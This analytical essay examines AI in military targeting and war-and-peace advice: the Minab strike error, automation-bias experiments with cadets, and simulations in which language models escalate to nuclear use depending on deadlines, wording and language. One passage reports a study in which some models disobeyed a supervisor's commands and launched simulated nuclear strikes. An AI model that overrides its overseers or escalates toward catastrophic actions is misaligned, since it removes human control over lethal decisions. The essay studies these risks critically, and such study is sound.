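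There is still a good case for the way the United States used AI. Fixed military sites and leaders are easiest to hit before a war scatters them, so striking a thousand targets in a day gave Iran less time to hide things than a slower campaign would have. The opening attacks killed Khamenei, which showed that precise intelligence still makes it possible to strike an enemy's most protected person. In March, Cooper said AI tools were letting his officers "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Former officials told Newsweek that the systems had largely worked as programmed. If Minab were the only serious mistake in 13,500 strikes, the error rate would be very low.

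Although the speed of the attacks is well established, their accuracy is not, because nobody has published a count of the mistakes other than Minab, which journalists and several governments have investigated. News organisations have reported the destruction of other civilian buildings. If even one record in 200 was out of date, about 67 of the 13,500 strikes would have hit the wrong target.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, objects more broadly that these systems are set up to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders confused speed and scale with victory. That mistake is the leaders' own, and American commanders made it in Vietnam with much slower machines. But leaders can more easily put off asking what the bombing is for when a platform can always offer another target.

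In July, Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Like the fall in truck traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in early 1972, this is ambiguous. It could mean that the bombing had destroyed most of what Iran needed to fight, or that what remained was not on the list. The attacks on tankers continued for months afterwards.

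## How do people and AI models behave when AI advises on war and peace?

People sometimes accept an AI's wrong advice, as the analyst behind the false report about the Chinese ship seems to have done. But in one experiment, future officers accepted wrong advice less than half as often as other people their age. In simulated crises, the same language model has used nuclear weapons almost always or almost never, depending on the rules of the game and the wording of the question. Governments have little evidence to check such advice against, because crises are rare and many of the records are secret.

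### Do people follow a machine's advice?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify military aircraft as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds for each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The adviser, which was right half the time, was either an AI or a human analyst, and either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

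Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed them on its advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot recognise its limits. The results fit this explanation, but the differences are modest and the sample included few experts, with only 25 people answering both quiz questions about AI correctly. Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

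A later experiment found that military cadets did this task differently from the public, although Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason why soldiers would. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for skill and knowledge of AI, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

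The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it was still in testing, which is sensible. But they were student volunteers, not officers in combat, and they took part three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, which would make ignoring AI advice a bigger problem than following it. That figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 easy rounds, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

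People have died both when crews disregarded an automated system that was right and when they relied on one that was wrong. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified it as civilian. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because the automated system misidentified friendly aircraft and crews were used to relying on its settings. Distrust was the right response in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer warning of incoming American missiles to be false.

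The cadets' results are encouraging for tasks like identifying aircraft, but less so for decisions about war. The cadets could see the aircraft, but a minister who reads that an enemy is about to attack usually has no picture to check the claim against. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people make more of these errors when a machine is almost always right, which the adviser in this experiment was not. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when the recommendations were wrong. That is so far above the cadets' 8 percent that the task and the setting must matter a great deal.

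### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers usually study what language models would advise by having them play governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases, a model used nuclear weapons.

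*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with national security experts in a war game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. On the rest, the models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked directly for a team's actions or had the model write out the team's discussion first.

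In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

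In 95 percent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without one, it lost every game against the other two models and rarely used nuclear weapons, so a test without a deadline would have made it look safe. With one, it won three-quarters of its games and used nuclear weapons in all of them.

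The rules of Payne's game explain some of this. Each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference. A large enough lead won the game, so making a concession helped the opponent win. Payne responded to the objection that the Cold War setting had steered the models towards escalation by pointing out that the three behaved very differently with the same leader profiles, and that each had played both sides. This is a good defence of the profiles, but the scoring still rewarded every model for escalating.

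*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. That risk applies more to software that can act by itself than to software that only advises.

### How much depends on the question?

Researchers have tested GPT-5.2 on nuclear decisions in three very different ways. One study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 151 written scenarios to eight models, changed the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. Another, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), had nine models make the last move in a strategy game against an opponent without nuclear weapons.

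| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis of up to 40 turns | In 64 percent of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions in a single crisis | In under 2 percent of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Make the final move in a game it had orders to win | In 100 percent of runs |

The first two rows differ partly because one percentage is a share of turns and the other a share of games. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2 percent of turns would use them at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the study designs. Jensen and colleagues gave no points for winning. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected victory, that a launch would win at once and that the opponent could not retaliate, and did not mention civilians.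 GPT-5.2 launched even when it was already winning without nuclear weapons. The result shows how the model plays a game that rewards launching, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would advise a government.

Touchent also found that the language of the prompt could affect whether a model launched. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs, though the prompt did not. When Claude was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of the English runs, but adding an instruction to think only in English raised this to 93 percent. Five of the nine models nearly always launched in any language. Language should not affect a decision about killing millions of people, so these differences are better evidence of unreliability than the launch rates themselves.

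Other changes of wording also changed the results. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that eight models' escalation rate in a dispute over Greenland rose from 10.7 to 28.6 percent when the scenario emphasised coercion.

Wording can also make models more cautious. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's simulation in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), using a small model that had little safety training. An instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

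Some of the escalation proved easy to prevent, at least in one model and one game. But if 50 words can make a model peaceful, a staff that wants a war can probably make it warlike with as few. The game also cannot show whether the extra caution was wise, because a government that never threatens to fight may invite an attack, and the game did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals.

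The models look much less warlike in some simulations. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as teams of American business students in four crisis exercises. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. They chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Random picks among the three to six options would have matched 17 to 33 percent of the time, so by the second round the models agreed with the students about as often as chance would predict.

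### Would the same model give the same advice tomorrow?

Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. In crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the prompts. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once would not see that the answer could change.

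Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If five officers in a headquarters each ask it the same question, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will get that recommendation. If that officer writes the briefing, a recommendation that came up by chance will look like the model's considered view.

Consistent advice is not necessarily good advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in crises but also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

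The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. This may be bias, or it may reflect real differences in policy, since some countries threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Jensen and colleagues could not tell which, because their questions had no correct answers and they had no expert answers to compare with the models'.

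### How far to trust a confident answer

When a question has a correct answer, testers can check how often a model should have admitted that it did not know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found in autumn 2026 that leading models guessed on between 4 and 59 percent of the questions they could not answer correctly and declined to answer the rest.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first guesses 59 percent of the time instead of declining to answer, which produces about 24 wrong answers. The second guesses 4 percent of the time and gives about 2. More than a quarter of the answers the first model gives are therefore wrong, compared with about 3 percent of the second's, though both sets may be equally fluent. In an intelligence summary, the first model would tend to fill a gap with a plausible detail, such as what a ship is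 carrying, where a careful analyst would write "unknown".

The rate covers guesses about facts but not forecasts, so it measures only part of calibration. It also doesn't account for how many questions a model can answer correctly. A model that answers far more questions correctly can make fewer mistakes overall despite a higher rate.

In Payne's simulation, the models forecast their opponents' moves. Without deadlines, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a ladder that went up to 1,000, and Gemini's by 149. With deadlines, the forecasts sometimes failed when accuracy mattered most. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, Gemini wrote that its opponent habitually did less than it announced, and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 then chose a nuclear campaign. Israeli officers had reasoned about Hamas's exercises in much the same way as Gemini.

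### Why decisions of war and peace are hard to learn from

Software can learn to recognise tanks from thousands of labelled pictures, but no comparable collection exists for decisions to go to war. Suppose a model puts the chance of war at 10 percent in each of 20 crises, and two of them lead to war. That result matches the forecasts, but if the true chance had been 20 percent each time, two wars or fewer would still have occurred about one time in five. Twenty crises are therefore too few to distinguish an accurate model from one that understates the risk by half, and 20 crises similar enough to compare may take decades to accumulate.

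Nuclear decisions are the extreme case. Payne points out that no great-power crisis since 1945 has led to nuclear use. Leaders may be strongly averse to nuclear weapons, or they may have been lucky. Language models learn about such decisions mostly from what people have written, including work by Cold War strategists who treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Payne suggests this is one reason the models used them so readily.

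Records of real crises are also incomplete, as in the dispute over the 1983 war scare, and even a full record may not reveal intentions. If historians still dispute a case, such as Hanoi's restraint in the spring of 1971, a model trained on it has to learn from one side's interpretation.

Opponents also learn from the history used to train models. Hezbollah spent six years preparing for an Israeli air campaign, so a model trained on earlier air campaigns would have learned the behavior of less prepared enemies. People also can't easily tell a successful warning from a false alarm.

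Governments can get around some of this by asking narrower questions, such as whether a particular division will move before the end of the month. The forecasters in the American tournament became well calibrated on hundreds of questions like that, and a government could score an AI the same way. But forecasting troop movements well does not show that a model can tell whether a leader will order an attack, which may be what the government most needs to know.

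### Could AI challenge what everyone in the room believes?

The case for AI advice is strongest when leaders have the facts but all agree on the wrong interpretation. The Israeli sergeant who warned of an invasion before October 2023 contradicted more senior officers. An AI model has no career to protect, and anyone could have asked one for the strongest argument that Hamas meant to carry out its plan. On the first day of the 2006 Lebanon war, a model could have set out the Israeli government's two options, a short air war and a large invasion, with the likely losses from each.

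There is some evidence that models can supply options that experts leave out. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions with "none of the above" added as an option. In arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Diplomats already know this idea, but the two specialists who wrote the list had left it out. In crisis scenarios, the models rejected the list in 12 of 64 answers, mostly to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

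A cabinet that consulted several models would probably hear some disagreement, since 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers in the crisis scenarios. If the whole government used the same model, it might hear less disagreement than before. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this reliance on one model "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it makes deception and surprise harder to recognise. Asking one model to imitate a whole cabinet may not help much, because Lamparth and colleagues found that the simulated players hardly responded to one another and that the models ignored differences in the players' backgrounds.

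An AI can argue for the majority as easily as against it, and the Greenland results suggest that a leading question is enough to change its advice. Leaders would therefore have to ask deliberately for the opposing case and take it seriously. None of these experiments tested whether officials made better decisions after hearing such a case from an AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers on the AI's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who had got every round right. If leaders behave the same way, AI will have the least influence on the most confident ones, like the senior officer who dismissed the sergeant's warning.

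## Which safeguards does the record support?

The best-supported safeguard is checking a report against a different source of information. Officers recognised the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 this way, and the lack of such a check contributed to the strike on the school at Minab. Experiments also support teaching people to judge how sure they are. The evidence for most other safeguards comes from individual wars and exercises. American policy now endorses many of these practices, but the Pentagon also wants new AI models in use within 30 days of release.

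### Two reviewers, one database

Suppose an army keeps a list of old military sites, and 20 of them have since become schools, clinics or homes. Its database is out of date for 15 of the 20, so a careful reviewer who consults it can notice a problem only at the other five. The reviewer catches four, and a second reviewer then goes through the 16 wrong entries that remain.

| What the second reviewer consults | Wrong entries after the first review | After the second |
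|---|---|---|
| The same database | 16 | About 15 |
| Current pictures and a web search | 16 | About 3 |

The lower row shows the result if the new sources reveal four in five of the remaining errors. Ten reviewers with the same database would still leave 15 wrong entries, and the list would look safer because ten people had signed it. Replacing one reviewer with a computer program that used the same database would change nothing.

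Similarly, Americans reviewed the school site several times without anyone updating the main target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relies on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

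One remedy is to show the source and date of the information beside each target. A reviewer who reads "naval base, pictures seven years old" has a reason to look again. Still, officers reportedly ignored such warnings before the Minab strike. A rule that keeps old entries off the strike list until someone has confirmed them would be harder to ignore.

The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag contradictions and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also tightened its pre-strike reviews, which now include more public information. That information is probably the most useful change because it gives reviewers a second source. But Maven cannot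 correct the military's official databases, so a wrong entry remains for the next user. Staff may also check less carefully now that the software looks for errors.

### Testing against an opponent who can cheat

Ordinary tests use targets that do not hide, so they miss the kind of adaptation that defeated sensors in Laos and Kosovo. Millennium Challenge 2002 is good evidence that an opponent free to choose its own tactics finds weaknesses quickly, and also that organisers can waste the lesson by restricting that opponent afterwards. Restarting such a test is reasonable if the final report includes the first result.

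The Pentagon already has a rule of this kind for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires new approval from senior officials for a modified weapon if the expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially. Because the directive covers weapons, it largely leaves out software like Maven that recommends targets to people. Enemy methods change all the time in a war, so a similar rule for decision-support systems would require frequent retesting. The XVIII Airborne Corps's 90-day cycles showed that soldiers and programmers can work at that pace, at least in exercises.

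Testing has limits too. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned a report from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and published its own observations alongside it. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* warns that machine learning can fail in ways testers cannot anticipate, and that a deceptive enemy can quickly make the training data obsolete.

### Stating what is unknown

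This safeguard has the best experimental evidence, since brief training reduced overconfidence among both the forecasters in the American tournament and the NATO officials. Both groups answered questions whose answers researchers could check. An intelligence staff could check its own estimates by writing down its probabilities and comparing them with events.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2025 that language models can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it. An officer can guard against some of this by asking a model the same question several times and reporting every answer. Requiring intelligence reports to state how the author knew each important fact would also help. The analyst who reported on the Chinese ship would then have had to write that a chatbot had inferred the cargo, and officials might have questioned the report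 before aircraft took off.

### Who should assess the damage?

According to Defense One (2026), Maven both finds targets and assesses the damage from strikes. Using one program for both tasks is efficient, but an error in identifying a target can carry over into the damage assessment. If the software mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher, it may later record a destroyed launcher.

An outside check can greatly change a damage estimate. In Kosovo, commanders first claimed about 120 hits on tanks and self-propelled guns, but investigators found 26 wrecks. The investigation took months and could not settle the true number. Outsiders can now do some of this work within days using satellite pictures, as they did after Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases.

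People who check results also need protection from those who want good news. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job after the agency's doubts about the 2025 bombing of Iran leaked. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after serious harm to civilians.

The United States had begun to build something closer to this. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. Some may have been defending their own work, but a current map of civilians is the kind of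 information missing at Minab.

### Practising without the system

Croxton reports that Maven has replaced several older data systems, so units that lose it may have no familiar system to go back to. Israel's Gaza division was defeated after it lost its sensors, which is a good reason for units to be able to fight without such systems, as Marcone's battalion did in Iraq. Neither case shows which training would give them that ability.

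CSET recommends that operators learn a system's limits, that those involved in lethal operations pass an examination, and that units regularly renew their certification. A unit could spend part of each certification with the software switched off. It could also practise with false data that trainers have secretly entered. This exercise would be harder because false data can look normal.

### What governments require

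The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, is meant to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as DoD ManTech reported at the time, but the Pentagon has never clearly defined that phrase. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is not even agreement on what an autonomous weapon is.

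On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the rules on weapons within 90 days, by 3 September. The same order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave officials until 3 October to propose standard methods for testing AI, so the new rules were due a month before the proposals for test methods. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to express concern about a rapid update and ask how he would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgment.

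Analysts disagree about how cautious the memorandum is. Klare (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026) thinks it is more careful than Trump's earlier policy because it demands rigorous testing and verification. Kane and Chaudhry (*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026) think it still puts speed first. They object that it makes no office responsible for ensuring that AI is reliable and provides no money for the work. The first objection is only partly right, because Trump told the defence secretary and two intelligence chiefs to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks. But no single office has the job, and officials can easily postpone work that has no budget.

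A draft of the 2027 defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June, comes closer to what the record supports. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its main provisions would require the Pentagon to test systems against "adaptive adversaries", keep records of how they selected targets, and collect data on failures and near misses. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office responsible for the tests by two-thirds.

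The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing its target. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Peru, had affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a useful statement from two rivals, but it is not a treaty, and neither side can verify what the other does.

Human control would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 either. If Brzezinski had woken Carter to report 2,200 missiles, the president would have had full control of the decision but would have been basing it on false information. Human control is a much stronger safeguard if the warning must also come from instruments that do not share a computer.

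### Where the advice conflicts with the plans for speed

In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. The Pentagon was still pressing ahead in early December, when a memo set near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

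CSET wants commanders to decide when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use a system, and to have officers who record its mistakes. This work takes time for each new model. Suppose a unit needs 45 days to test a model and a new one comes out every 60 days. If the unit has to switch within 30 days of each release, it will spend 15 of every 60 days using a model it has not finished testing.

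Kane and Chaudhry argue that such haste defeats its own purpose, because soldiers will distrust and stop using a model whose weaknesses nobody has studied. The West Point cadets were more willing to follow a thoroughly tested adviser, which gives this argument some support.

The ICRC's recommendations conflict more directly with the plans. It wants people to make the legal judgments, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and it thinks relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to meet the duty to consider the available information. It also wants users to be able to check the output against another source and to have time to think. At the rate of targeting decisions Army leaders hope for, few people could find and read a second source in time.

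The US Army's own guidance gives some support for slowing down. A 2016 handbook, which the ICRC cites, recommends "tactical patience" to reduce civilian casualties. But extra time helps only if people use it to check, as the report about the Chinese ship showed.

### What does delay cost?

Checks take time, and people can die during the delay. A rocket launcher may fire or drive away, or an enemy with fewer scruples may act first. People also make deadly mistakes without AI, as when American pilots shot down two American helicopters in 1994. The ICRC acknowledges the argument that faster analysis of more information could help armies protect civilians. Keeping AI out until the safeguards are perfect would mean accepting the mistakes people make without it.

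How much a delay matters depends on what can happen during it. Suppose a drone finds what is probably a rocket launcher, with a 20 percent chance that it is a lorry. The launcher's rocket would kill two people on average, and striking the lorry would kill five civilians. An immediate strike would kill an average of 0.2 × 5, or one civilian. A five-minute check would recognise four lorries in five, cutting that average to 0.2. But if a quarter of launchers fired during the check, their rockets would kill an average of 0.8 × 0.25 × 2, or 0.4 people. The total would be 0.6 deaths, so checking would be better. If three-quarters fired, the total would be 1.4, and an immediate strike would be better. The two choices are equal when half the launchers fire.

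The objection is therefore strong for shooting down missiles and for targets that are about to fire, though acting quickly is risky even there, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed. It is also strong for steps that commanders can easily reverse, such as sending a fighter to look or raising an alert, as Israel could have done on the night of 6 October 2023.

Lack of time is a weak reason to skip checks on buildings that have been on a target list for years, because nothing is lost while someone looks at a new picture. Even if commanders need to strike them all on the first day of a war, they can check them before it begins.

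The argument is also weak for starting a war, where a government usually has days or weeks and cannot take the decision back. Nuclear warning is a harder case, because a leader who waits may lose the missiles or be killed. Faster advice would shorten the wait without making the warning more reliable. A better remedy is weapons that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines at sea, because a leader who has them can wait for confirmation.
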